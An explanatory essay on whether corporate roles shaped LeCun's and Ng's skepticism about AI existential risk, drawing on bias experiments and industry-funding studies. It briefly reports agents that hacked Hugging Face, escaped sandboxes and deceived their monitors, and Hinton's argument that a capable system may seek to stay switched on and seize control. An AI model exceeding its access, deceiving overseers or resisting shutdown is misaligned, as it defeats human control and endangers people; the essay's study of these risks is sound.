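# Did Corporate Roles Shape Senior AI Researchers' Skepticism About Existential Risk?

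## The researchers, their employers and the disagreement

Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng are computer scientists who built much of their careers on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting very large sets of internal numbers. Nearly all modern AI systems use them. All three men have taught at universities and worked for large technology companies. They watched the same systems improve over the same years, but Hinton came to think AI might kill everyone, while LeCun and Ng think this fear is unfounded.

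Differences in expertise don't obviously explain the split, so some critics look to the researchers' corporate ties. LeCun was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, and Ng has founded or led several AI businesses. Hinton left Google in 2023, saying that he wanted to speak about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. The critics infer that LeCun and Ng believe what serves their companies' interests, and that Hinton's warnings show what a researcher says once he is free to speak.

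### What they disagree about

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. This includes a world in which people survive but can never again overrule the machines, but not job losses or fake images, however bad they become. Public statements often use narrower wording. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it. Zahn (2023), in *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*, put the number of signatories at 350, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

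Here, a "skeptic" is a researcher who judges existential risk from AI to be negligible or too remote to act on, and a "concerned researcher" is one who judges it large enough to demand action now. A skeptic can still worry about AI's lesser harms. Ng, for example, has asked the US Senate for safety rules on medical devices and self-driving cars, and for more openness from platforms with many users.

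Hinton and Ng have both explained their views using the same imaginary case, in which someone tells an AI to cut carbon dioxide and it decides to get rid of people. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that Hinton thinks a moderately intelligent system might do this, but a really smart one would understand that the aim was to give people a better world. That doesn't reassure him much, because a system pursuing almost any large goal may work out for itself that it should stay switched on and take control to achieve it.

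Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to a Senate forum in December 2023, made the carbon case the first step of a calculation covering the next hundred years:

- A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000, since today's systems already know that people want them to obey the law and do no harm.
- Other leading systems fail to spot it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1 in 100.
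- The rogue system gains the means to kill every human being: less than 1 in 100.

Multiplied together, these give 1 in 10,000,000. Ng called the exercise hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but said he believed the risk of this scenario was vanishingly small regardless.

Multiplying the figures works only if each is the probability of a step *given that the earlier steps have already happened*. A system able to slip past its rivals is presumably also better than most at getting hold of weapons, so the later figures may need to be a good deal higher than they would be if each step were considered alone. The calculation also covers only one scenario, and only extinction. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), submitted to the same forum, described a slower route that Ng's three steps don't include, in which organizations hand one decision after another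 to AI to keep up with competitors.

Hinton's figure is a million times Ng's and covers a period one-tenth as long. 董's article *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, relays a BBC interview of 10 September 2026 in which Hinton said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was not "unreasonable". He also said that the odds are very hard to estimate, because people have never before made anything that might be cleverer than themselves.

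The men disagree mainly about whether people will stay in charge of AI, rather than about what it will be able to do. Bengio wrote in 2023 that he, Hinton and LeCun all expected AI to match people at most knowledge work within a few years to a few decades. LeCun said that June that there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people, though he thought it would take many years. On whether people will stay in charge, Taylor (2023) reported LeCun's answer in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, which was that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it."

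A recent incident did little to narrow the disagreement between LeCun and Hinton. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were leaky. Hinton makes a similar complaint, that present systems mainly work to achieve whatever goal people give them. LeCun considers this an engineering fault that competent people can prevent, while Hinton, who noted that the agents had also deceived the researchers watching them, considers it a warning about stronger systems.

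### Why senior researchers' opinions carry weight

Researchers cannot test human extinction by experiment, and there are no past cases from which to compute a rate. Bengio conceded to the senators that people can be only so confident about dangers that researchers have not reproduced in a laboratory, but said that all the academic work he knew of pointed to catastrophe as a distinct possibility. Lawmakers who want to know the odds therefore ask eminent people for their opinions.

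The Senate forum at which Bengio and Ng appeared is a fair example. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) said the forum would cover the long-term risks of AI and "preventing doomsday scenarios", with an hour on the risks and an hour on solutions. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists fifteen outside participants, seven of them from companies or investment firms, including Anthropic and OpenAI. It lists Bengio as a university professor and Ng as managing general partner of AI Fund, which builds and finances AI start-ups.

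Such invitations have since become more prestigious. Hinton addressed a closed briefing for US senators on 16 September 2026 and told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. Two months later, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*, he briefed the European Union's heads of government alongside Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral. He also gave a blunt public warning in Dublin, which Burne (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' warns humanity could be 'toast'*.

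In his Senate statement, Ng asked for something better than appeals to authority and "taking the average of people's opinions". He proposed that government agencies and academics work through concrete scenarios step by step. That seems right, but his own worked example depends on three numbers that he estimated using his own judgment, so readers still have to decide how far to trust him.

### Four careers

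Hinton began working on neural networks as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972. He joined Google in 2013, when it paid $44 million for a company he had built with two of his students (Prakash, 2023, *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*). He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He now thinks that AI could remove people, or take control from them, as a by-product of pursuing other goals, and that governments should have independent evaluators test new models.

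LeCun worked in Hinton's Toronto group in the late 1980s and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Bengio. He has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs. Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, describes it as a Paris company building "world models" for industry, meaning AI that learns to predict how its surroundings will change. LeCun now thinks that AI wiping out humanity is nothing to worry about "at all", and that the recent incidents came from bad design and poor oversight.

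Ng is best known to the public as a teacher, through the online course company Coursera. He has personal ties to people on the other side of the argument. He taught machine learning to Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI (SiliconANGLE, *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction*, 2023), and once worked with Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic. He now says that the warnings are "much more science fiction than science", and that AI companies encourage them to get attention and influence the rules they will face (Constantin, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, 2026).

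Yoshua Bengio is a useful comparison because he has the same award as Hinton and LeCun and a similar scientific background, but he stayed mainly in academia. He is a concerned researcher. CBS News describes him as the most cited scientist alive in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026). His case alone can't show whether corporate roles shaped researchers' views, since he is one person and people who choose universities may differ in other ways from those who choose companies. He also has interests of his own, having co-founded a commercial AI company, Element AI, and later LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI safety and has to raise money for it.

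| | Universities and nonprofits | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hinton | University of Toronto (from 1987, with a spell in London 1998–2001; now emeritus) | DNNresearch, co-founder (2012–13); Google (2013–23) |
| LeCun | New York University (since 2003) | Bell Labs and its successor AT&T Labs (1988–2002); Facebook, later Meta (2013–25); AMI Labs, founder (since 2025) |
| Ng | Stanford University (since 2002; now adjunct) | Google Brain, co-founder (2011); Coursera, co-founder (2012); Baidu, chief scientist (2014–17); DeepLearning.AI and Landing AI, founder (2017); AI Fund (since 2018); Amazon, director (from 2024) |
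| Bengio | Université de Montréal (since 1993); Mila, an AI research institute, founder; LawZero, founder (2025) | Element AI, co-founder (2016–20) |

### Chronology

- **December 2013:** Facebook hires LeCun to lead a new AI research laboratory, nine months after Google bought Hinton's company.
- **May 2014:** Baidu, the Chinese search company, makes Ng its chief scientist.
- **March 2019:** Hinton, LeCun and Bengio win the 2018 Turing Award.
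- **March 2023:** Bengio signs an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI. Hinton does not.
- **May 2023:** Hinton leaves Google. The Center for AI Safety publishes its sentence on extinction.
- **June 2023:** LeCun, still at Meta, calls the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous".
- **December 2023:** Bengio and Ng give the Senate forum opposite advice.
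- **October 2024:** Hinton wins the Nobel Prize.
- **November 2025:** LeCun announces that he is leaving Meta to start a company.
- **September–November 2026:** An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigns with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hinton and Bengio press for action. Ng and LeCun dismiss the alarm.

### Two forms of the claim

The critics' claim comes in two forms, and they need different evidence.

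The strong claim is that LeCun and Ng would now judge existential risk to be substantially higher if they had spent the same years without corporate roles. A corporate role here means a job, directorship, founder's position or shareholding in a company whose value depends on AI. For the claim to be true, each man must have had a stake in the answer, and that stake must have favored a low estimate. The second condition isn't obvious, since Altman and Amodei also sell AI and both have talked publicly about catastrophe. The stake must also have changed what LeCun and Ng believe, rather than just what they say aloud or which jobs they were willing to take. Finally, the effect must be large enough to explain much of the disagreement. Lowering someone's estimate from 2% to 1% would be a real bias, but it would explain very little of a millionfold disagreement.

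The weak form of the claim is that a researcher's corporate role is a reason for caution about his views on existential risk. Someone who knows nothing else about the subject should give LeCun's or Ng's reassurance less weight, though possibly only a little less, than the same words from an equally qualified person with nothing to gain. This doesn't require showing that the job influenced either man's thinking, just as a judge steps aside from a case involving a relative's firm without anyone having to prove that the ruling would have been biased.

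Establishing the weak form of the claim does not establish the strong form, though the two are easy to conflate. Neither bears directly on how dangerous AI is, because LeCun could be right even if he held his opinion entirely because of Meta.

Both forms apply equally to people who raise the alarm. LeCun says that those working in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and Ng told the Senate that large companies, nonprofits and individual speakers all stand to gain from fear. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on it, referring to those who predict doom. Hinton's case is hard to fit into any of these accounts. He held a corporate role for ten years, so if such roles produce reassuring views, he should have held such views, at least until the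 spring of 2023.

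## How a job could shape what a researcher says about risk

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, made the case against industry skeptics in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), two years before Hinton left Google. He sorts skeptics by the source of their skepticism. Some know little about AI, some know AI but not AI safety, and some have heard only weak versions of the argument for AI risk. The last group has a conflict of interest, meaning that they stand to gain or lose by the answer to a question on which others want their impartial judgment.

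Yampolskiy argues that people who develop AI benefit from being left alone. If the public came to believe that AI might be catastrophic, developers could face expensive safety work, lose ground to competitors, or be stopped by a moratorium or ban. A researcher's salary, stock options, reputation and future jobs all depend on avoiding this, so the researcher will find it very hard to accept that their own product might be unsafe. Yampolskiy considers this conflict of interest so plain that it "would be flagged by any ethics panel". He isn't accusing anyone of fraud, and he calls the skeptics smart and ethical.

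He supports this with the examples of tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and oil companies, which rejected the link between fossil fuels and climate change "despite knowing better". He also quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that a man has trouble understanding something if his salary depends on his not understanding it.

An oil company that denies what it knows is lying, though, while Sinclair's man really doesn't understand. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, recount that Exxon produced compelling evidence of climate change in the late 1970s, with remarkably accurate temperature forecasts, and chose not to disclose it. This counts somewhat against Sinclair, because Exxon's scientists had as clear a conflict of interest as anyone and still got the answer right. Weatherall,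 O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, note that the tobacco industry's own research had already linked smoking to health risks when the industry began its campaign of doubt. These cases are good evidence that companies hide bad news, but much weaker evidence that a salary stops scientists from seeing it. To use the Exxon comparison against LeCun, a critic would need something like a memo in which he told Meta that the risk was high.

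Yampolskiy later became more cautious about motives. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey with the same main title, write that they cannot "in good faith" say whether any skeptic's argument has an ulterior motive, and suggest that readers look for motives on both sides. (Their introduction also promises to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", so the caution has limits.)

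### Biased belief, restrained speech and selection

Someone who says a job "influenced" a researcher could mean that it changed his views, that it changed what he is willing to say, or just that people with his views tend to get jobs like his.

A biased belief is a sincere belief that would have been different if the person's interests had been different. This is close to what the philosopher Torsten Wilholt calls preference bias, where a result "unduly reflects the researchers' preference for it" (quoted in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture*, 2023). The person usually doesn't notice the bias. According to *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020), many effects of a conflict of interest operate below awareness, and people find justifications afterwards. Asking a researcher whether his job has affected his opinion is therefore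 nearly useless, because he will sincerely say no either way.

Restrained speech means saying less than one believes, or a milder version of it, because of one's position. Selection means that people who already hold a view end up in certain jobs, so the job and the view go together even though neither changed the other.

A job could affect what a researcher says about risk without making him lie, that is, assert something he believes to be false. Suppose a researcher privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. If he avoids the subject, or says only that AI "raises serious questions", he is holding back. If he says the chance is zero, he is lying. A second researcher, whose job has led him to believe the chance is 1% and who says so, is biased but honest. If a third already believed it was 1% when he applied, the company may just have hired a skeptic.

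The table shows what to expect in each case if the company gains from the public thinking that AI is safe.

| | On joining | While staying | On leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased belief | The researcher's estimate of the risk drifts down, in private as well as in public | It stays low, and he demands more of worrying evidence than of reassuring evidence | It may drift back up, slowly or not at all |
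| Restrained speech | His public statements become milder or rarer, and his private ones don't change | A gap remains between what he says in public and in private | His public statements soon catch up with his private ones |
| Selection | Nothing changes, because the view came before the job | Individuals don't change because of the job, but those who come to disagree with the company tend to quit | Leaving changes nothing; any new view came first and may be why he left |
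| Lying | He begins to say things that he believes are false | Private documents contradict his public statements | He may keep lying, since a confession would cost him his reputation |

Departures are least informative about whether a job biased a researcher's beliefs. Someone who has argued for ten years that the risk is negligible still has those arguments, and a public reputation tied to them, after leaving. They may also still own company shares. So continued skepticism after leaving doesn't show that the job had no effect. And someone who becomes worried after leaving may have seen new evidence that would have worried them even if they had stayed.

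If a job restrains what a researcher says, the restraint should end fairly soon after the researcher leaves, unless some obligation remains. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that scientists at technology companies generally need approval to publish and sign extensive non-disclosure agreements, which can outlast the job. Pressure of this kind also exists outside companies. Yampolskiy mentions that some senior researchers were worried about how a paper on deliberately malicious AI would affect the field's development and funding, so they contacted its authors.

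There was plenty of evidence in 2026 that people inside AI companies were guarded in what they said about risk. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, some of whom feared that executives would put profits before safety. In July, employees of several leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among those who signed. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user made on 28 July, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Some of those 267 presumably feared their employers, though people have other reasons for keeping their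 names off a list. The list also leaves out anyone who agreed with the statement but didn't sign it.

But 867 people did give their names. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, two colleagues who were staying publicly backed parts of his account. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Nolan (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

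So a corporate role doesn't always silence people or make them complacent. Anthropic may be unusual, since it has long presented itself as the company most concerned about safety. Giving an alarming estimate is probably less risky for an employee there than elsewhere, and the company probably attracts worried people to begin with. Mills's sources spoke anonymously about unreleased models and their own bosses, while Hubinger gave his estimate of extinction under his own name. This is only one comparison, but it is consistent with employees guarding confidential facts and criticism of management more closely than their general opinions about AI.

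Restrained speech therefore doesn't explain LeCun's and Ng's skepticism well. People who hold back tend to go quiet or hedge, and neither man did. LeCun's phrase "preposterously ridiculous", from his time at Meta, went much further than caution required. If he privately believed otherwise, he was lying, and that more serious charge needs better evidence. The critics' claim about these two men has to rest mainly on biased belief, and the main alternative explanation is selection.

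### How selection works without changing anyone's mind

In 2017, the philosophers of science Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner described how a company can shift a whole field's conclusions without corrupting any individual scientist. They called this industrial selection and used a class of heart drugs as their example.

Irregular heartbeats often come before heart attacks, so in the 1970s researchers began testing drugs that suppress them. Some researchers measured whether patients died, while others measured only whether the heartbeat became regular. Zocalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion* explains that drug companies favored the researchers who measured only heartbeats, who could then run more studies. These researchers correctly found that the drugs steadied the heartbeat, and doctors began prescribing them. But the drugs also made patients more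 likely to die, and more than 100,000 people may have died before this became clear.

Suppose seven laboratories measure deaths and three measure heartbeats, each publishes one study a year, and only the heartbeat studies favor the drug. Three studies in ten then favor it. If a company's money triples the output of the three heartbeat laboratories, nine studies in sixteen favor it, although no laboratory has changed what it measures.

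Holman and Bruner built a computer simulation of the process, with communities of 20 scientists trying to find out which of two treatments is better. It works roughly like this:

1. Each scientist *i* has methods that give the company's treatment an apparent success rate *pᵢ*. The simulation draws these rates from a bell curve around a common value *p*, with variance σ². A larger σ² means that the scientists' methods differ more.
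2. Scientists use whichever treatment they think better. They then revise their beliefs in light of their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
3. The company funds any scientist whose *pᵢ* is above a threshold *T*, and the money raises that scientist's productivity by an amount *F*.
4. Some scientists leave the community and new ones enter, and the process repeats.

Even with low values of *F* and *T*, the company's money quickly moved the community away from agreement on the better treatment. More variety in methods made this easier, because the company had more friendly scientists to choose from. Holman and Bruner also added a public agency that funded scientists on merit, but this made things worse because the company's favorites had already become more productive and so looked more deserving.

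Hiring can produce a similar pattern more simply. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 30 of whom are skeptical about existential risk, and a firm hires 6 of the skeptics (20%) and 7 of the other 70 researchers (10%). Nobody has changed their mind, but skeptics now make up 6 of the firm's 13 researchers (46%) and 24 of the 87 outside it (28%). Someone who surveyed the field might well conclude that working for the firm makes people skeptical.

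Suppose instead that the firm ignores opinions when hiring. It hires 4 skeptics and 9 others, close to the proportions in the field, and 2 of the 9 become skeptics because of their new interests. Again, 6 of the 13 are skeptics, compared with 26 of the 87 researchers outside the firm (30%). Someone with only a single survey could hardly distinguish this firm from the one that changed nobody's mind. Asking the same 13 people before and after they joined would easily show the difference.

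People leaving can also widen the gap. If 3 of the original firm's 7 non-skeptics later resign in alarm, 6 of the remaining 10 (60%) will be skeptics, even though nobody has been persuaded to become one.

A firm may hire few researchers who worry about extinction even if it never asks applicants about the subject. It may look for people who are eager to build products, and worried researchers may not apply. A company that advertises its concern about safety, by contrast, will probably attract worried staff.

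The simulation fits drug research better than it fits the debate about existential risk. In drug research, selection changes the balance of published results, and other scientists reasonably respond to what they read. No experiment measures the probability of human extinction, but a company can give a skeptic a title, a budget and a larger audience. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which funding leads to publications and promotion, so the people an industry favored become prominent, and so do their views.

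A company can also promote a view without employing anyone who holds it, by publicizing only the research that supports it. Weatherall and colleagues call this selective sharing. In 1954 a tobacco industry committee sent a pamphlet emphasizing favorable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. In simulations by Weatherall and colleagues, a propagandist who passed on only genuine findings from unbiased scientists could leave policymakers nearly certain of a falsehood while the scientists reached the truth. If something similar happens with AI, the public may hear a lopsided set of opinions from experts who are all sincere and whose views were not influenced by money.

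### Two test cases

Suppose a researcher, Maria, thought in 2012 that existential risk from AI was negligible. She joined an AI company in 2013 and still thought so in 2023. This looks like selection, because the job can't have caused a view she already held.

Nutrition science has a real case of this kind. In the 1960s the Sugar Research Foundation, an industry body, paid a group of Harvard doctors to write a literature review that downplayed sugar's role in heart disease and emphasized fat's. When researchers documented the payment in 2016, many people concluded that the industry had bought the result. Two historians, David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer, replied that the doctors already blamed fat and had published influential work supporting that view. They added that the main scientist on the other side had funding from the dairy and egg industries. According to Zocalo Public Square's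 account, the doctors did already hold their view, but the payment was still industrial selection because it changed how much evidence there was for each side.

Whether Maria's belief is biased, however, depends on what she would have thought *without* the job, which may differ from what she thought *before* it. AI improved enormously between 2012 and 2023. Perhaps she would have followed that progress at a university and raised her estimate to 10%, while at the company her interests kept her from taking it seriously. Her belief would then be biased even though it never changed. Because she held it before she took the job, the job can't be why she first adopted it. But this is weaker evidence that the job had no effect, and it gets weaker as the evidence about AI changes.

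Her colleague Tom also arrived as a skeptic. After five years he now thinks the risk is 10%, but he says nothing about it in public. The job has restrained his speech without keeping his belief low. To outsiders he looks just like Maria. If he resigns and speaks out, they will probably assume he changed his mind when he resigned, and only emails, a diary or colleagues he had confided in could show that he changed it earlier. If he tells an interviewer while still employed that the risk is negligible, he is lying rather than just staying silent.

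### The argument in premises

With these distinctions in place, the critics' argument can be set out like this:

1. The researcher had an interest in low perceived risk.
2. Interests of that kind bend people's judgment or speech.
3. In this case, the researcher's view would have been different without the interest.
4. So the view deserves less weight.

Evidence for premise 1 comes from contracts, shareholdings and dates, together with an account of how the company gains when people think AI is safe. The contracts, shareholdings and dates are usually easier to establish than the gain. Whether AI companies do gain from reassurance is disputed. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that they publicize future dangers, whereas older industries denied harm.

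A researcher can have little incentive to think carefully about existential risk, even though his own life is at stake. His private estimate of the risk barely affects whether humanity survives, but it immediately affects how he feels about going to work.

Premise 2 is a general claim about people, and the best evidence for it would come from experiments that randomly give some participants a stake and compare their judgments with everyone else's. Studies of real industries are less conclusive than they seem. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that, across many fields, research linked to industry leans toward the results that industry prefers, and notes that this can happen without fraud because companies support scientists whose methods already suit them. So figures showing that tobacco-funded scientists found fewer links between second-hand smoke and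 cancer would look much the same whether the money changed the scientists' judgment or went to scientists who were already doubtful.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to justify some caution about a researcher's opinion, but not to determine how much. The strong claim about LeCun and Ng also needs premise 3, which is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe what LeCun would have said if he had never joined Meta. Statements from before the job, private records, and comparisons with similar researchers who stayed in universities all help, but each leaves room for another explanation. We can't tell from early statements what a researcher would have come to believe later without the job, and those who stayed in universities may have differed from the start.

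If selection explains everything, premise 3 is false, but a version of the conclusion still holds. The six skeptics at the invented firm are no less reliable than they were before it hired them. But the firm's 13 researchers are not a fair sample of the field, so it would be a mistake to conclude anything from the fact that nearly half of them are unworried.

Another problem with premise 3 is that a job changes what a researcher knows as well as what he stands to gain. People inside an AI company can see unreleased systems, watch them fail, and talk every day to the engineers who fix them. This might reasonably make someone less worried or more worried, and it seems to have made many of the employees who spoke to Mills more worried. If a researcher's estimate fell after he joined a company, a critic would still have to show that the researcher's interests lowered it, rather than what he learned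 there.

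## What experiments show about interests and judgment

Researchers can test premise 2, that interests bias people's judgment, by randomly assigning people different stakes. People who already leaned one way then end up in each group in about equal numbers, so selection can't explain a difference between the groups.

### A lawsuit read from two sides

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had pairs of people play the plaintiff and defendant in a case where a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a collision. According to lecture notes by the economist David Autor (2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*), both players read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas lawsuit, and each knew the other had the same pages. They guessed what a judge had awarded after reading the file, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000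 of the actual award, which was $30,560. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, at a rate of one real dollar for every $10,000, and paid "legal fees" for every five minutes of delay.

Some pairs learned their roles before they read the file. The others read the file and guessed the award, then learned their roles just before negotiating. When bargaining began, the plaintiffs in both groups wanted a large payment and the defendants wanted a small one. The groups differed only in whether people already had a stake when they read the evidence. If a stake just makes people bluff or bargain harder, both groups should have settled about equally often.

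Of the pairs who knew their roles while reading the case, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned their roles afterward. Knowing the role first also widened the gap between the two players' guesses of the judge's award by roughly $25,500, according to a later comparison of such studies in *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021). The stake seems to have biased the players mainly while they were reading. According to Autor, the design was based on the hypothesis that people find it easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

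On this account, a scientist who weighed the arguments about AI at a university and then joined a company has some protection against bias, but only when judging the evidence he had already weighed. Most of the evidence about today's AI systems appeared after Hinton and LeCun took their corporate jobs in 2013.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment on computers. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller. The effect on guesses about the judge was 0.93 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) in the original and 0.39 in the replication.

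Three of the original researchers, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), tested a remedy for the bias in *Creating Convergence*, using the same lawsuit and 98 business students. They asked some of the students to list the weaknesses of their own case before guessing. The average gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses was $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it, and failures to settle fell from 35% to 4%. In related work, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune. So a researcher's assurance that he is aware of his conflict of interest is weak evidence that he has corrected for it. A fair account of the weak points in his own argument is probably better evidence.

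### Arguing for a side

A role may bias judgment even when no money is at stake. Holger Spamann, who teaches law at Harvard, had his students argue a real insider-trading case in mock Supreme Court hearings and then predict, anonymously, who would win. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (2020), he reports that over 50% of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. Students who played judges fell in between. Most of the students had received their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier. Reminding some of them that he now wanted the opinion of a "neutral, sober observer" made no detectable difference.

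Schwardmann and colleagues tested whether the effect seen in law students, who are new to advocacy, persists in people who argue as a serious hobby. At four international debating competitions, they surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 topics. The organizers assigned sides at random, and debaters had 15 minutes to prepare after learning their topic and side. The researchers surveyed them just before they spoke and paid them for accurate answers.

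Debaters estimated the probability that claims helpful to one side were true. Before a debate on free movement within the European Union, for example, they estimated how likely it was that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in Europe's passport-free zone. Across all topics, the two sides' estimates differed by 7.2 percentage points, with each side giving higher probabilities to claims that helped it. When debaters estimated the chance that their side would win most of the other debates on the same topic, the gap was 5.9 points. The way they divided money between charities showed no clear effect until after the debate.

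After debaters listened to the other side for an hour, the factual gap narrowed to 5.1 points, a change that could be due to chance, and the gap in confidence didn't narrow. Most of the shift in factual beliefs remained the next day. Experienced debaters showed about half as much bias as newer ones on the factual questions, but just as much when judging which side had the stronger case, which is closer to what people ask of Hinton and LeCun.

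Part of the cause was that the debaters thought up more arguments for their own side than for the other, and then did not allow for the imbalance. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side also scored higher, so persuading oneself may help a debater score well.

These results complicate the critics' explanation, which is based on salaries and shares. Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" partly because earlier experiments found that the bias persisted after people gave up the role and no longer had a motive. If the bias can persist without a motive, years of publicly rebutting predictions of doom might entrench a low estimate of the risk with or without Meta's money. Publicly warning about doom for years might also entrench a high estimate.

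### Advice for a commission

*Bribing the Self* (2020), by Uri Gneezy and three co-authors, returns to financial incentives. They asked 900 online workers to advise a client on a choice between two investments, and offered a commission for recommending one of them. Some advisers learned which investment paid the commission before they examined the two, and others only afterwards. As in the lawsuit experiment, everyone had the same reason to give bad advice when they advised the client, but only the first group could let the money influence how they assessed the investments.

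Advisers who learned about the commission first were more likely to say the client would prefer the commissioned investment. Schwardmann and colleagues calculated the difference as 34 percentage points, the largest standardized effect in the laboratory studies they compared. But nobody paid the advisers to report that belief accurately, so some of them may have been defending advice they knew was poor.

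A smaller experiment by Chen and Gesche (2017) partly answers this doubt. They also paid advisers to recommend a particular investment, then let the advisers choose an investment for themselves. A commission made the advisers 17 percentage points more likely to choose the investment they had been recommending, even though they now bore the consequences. It's hard to see why they would do this unless they had partly convinced themselves.

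### Paid experts

The experiment closest to a corporate scientist's situation involved psychologists and psychiatrists who assess sex offenders for American courts. Prosecution experts tended to rate the same offenders as more dangerous than defense experts did, even with the same scoring instruments. This could be because lawyers chose experts who already leaned their way or because experts came to favor whoever hired them, as Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) point out in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*. The same question applies to the critics' claim about LeCun and Ng.

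Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues deceived forensic experts to test whether the side that hires them biases their judgment. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers offered experienced practitioners a free two-day workshop in return for paid work on what was supposedly a large batch of case files. Weeks later, the experts returned, met a real attorney and scored four offenders. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, the researchers report that they paid 108 experts, who all scored the same four files and were randomly assigned to believe that one side or the other was paying them.

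Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defense. The difference varied between comparisons, up to 0.85 standard deviations. These were trained people with an ethical duty to be impartial, using standard instruments in their own field, and no lawyer had chosen them for their opinions. In follow-up surveys, they often recognized the problem in their profession but not in themselves.

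| Who took part | What the lottery decided | What shifted | Effect (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mock litigants, 1995 | Learning their role before or after reading | Gap between guesses about the judge | 0.93 |
| Mock litigants, 2019 replication | The same | The same | 0.39 |
| Paid advisers | Learning of the commission before or after examining the investments | Belief about what the client would prefer | 1.52 |
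| Forensic experts | Which side seemed to be paying | Risk scores for the same offenders | Up to 0.85 |
| Competitive debaters | Which side to argue | Beliefs about facts | 0.26 |
| Competitive debaters | Which side to argue | Confidence in their side's case | 0.23 |

Across its three measures, the debating study's average effect was about a fifth of the average in the laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect the laboratory average is higher because journals prefer striking results and laboratory researchers pick tasks with plenty of room for bias. Their estimate is therefore probably a better guide to ordinary life than the laboratory estimates. However, debaters aren't on a company's payroll, and the forensic experts, who were paid, showed a larger effect.

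### Research that industries pay for

Studies of industry-funded science involve much larger stakes and much longer careers. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles on whether secondhand smoke is harmful. Authors with tobacco industry ties wrote 31 of them, and 29 of those (94%) concluded that it was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 reviews (13%) reached that conclusion. An article's quality, topic, year and peer review status did not predict its conclusion once Barnes and Bero accounted for industry ties.

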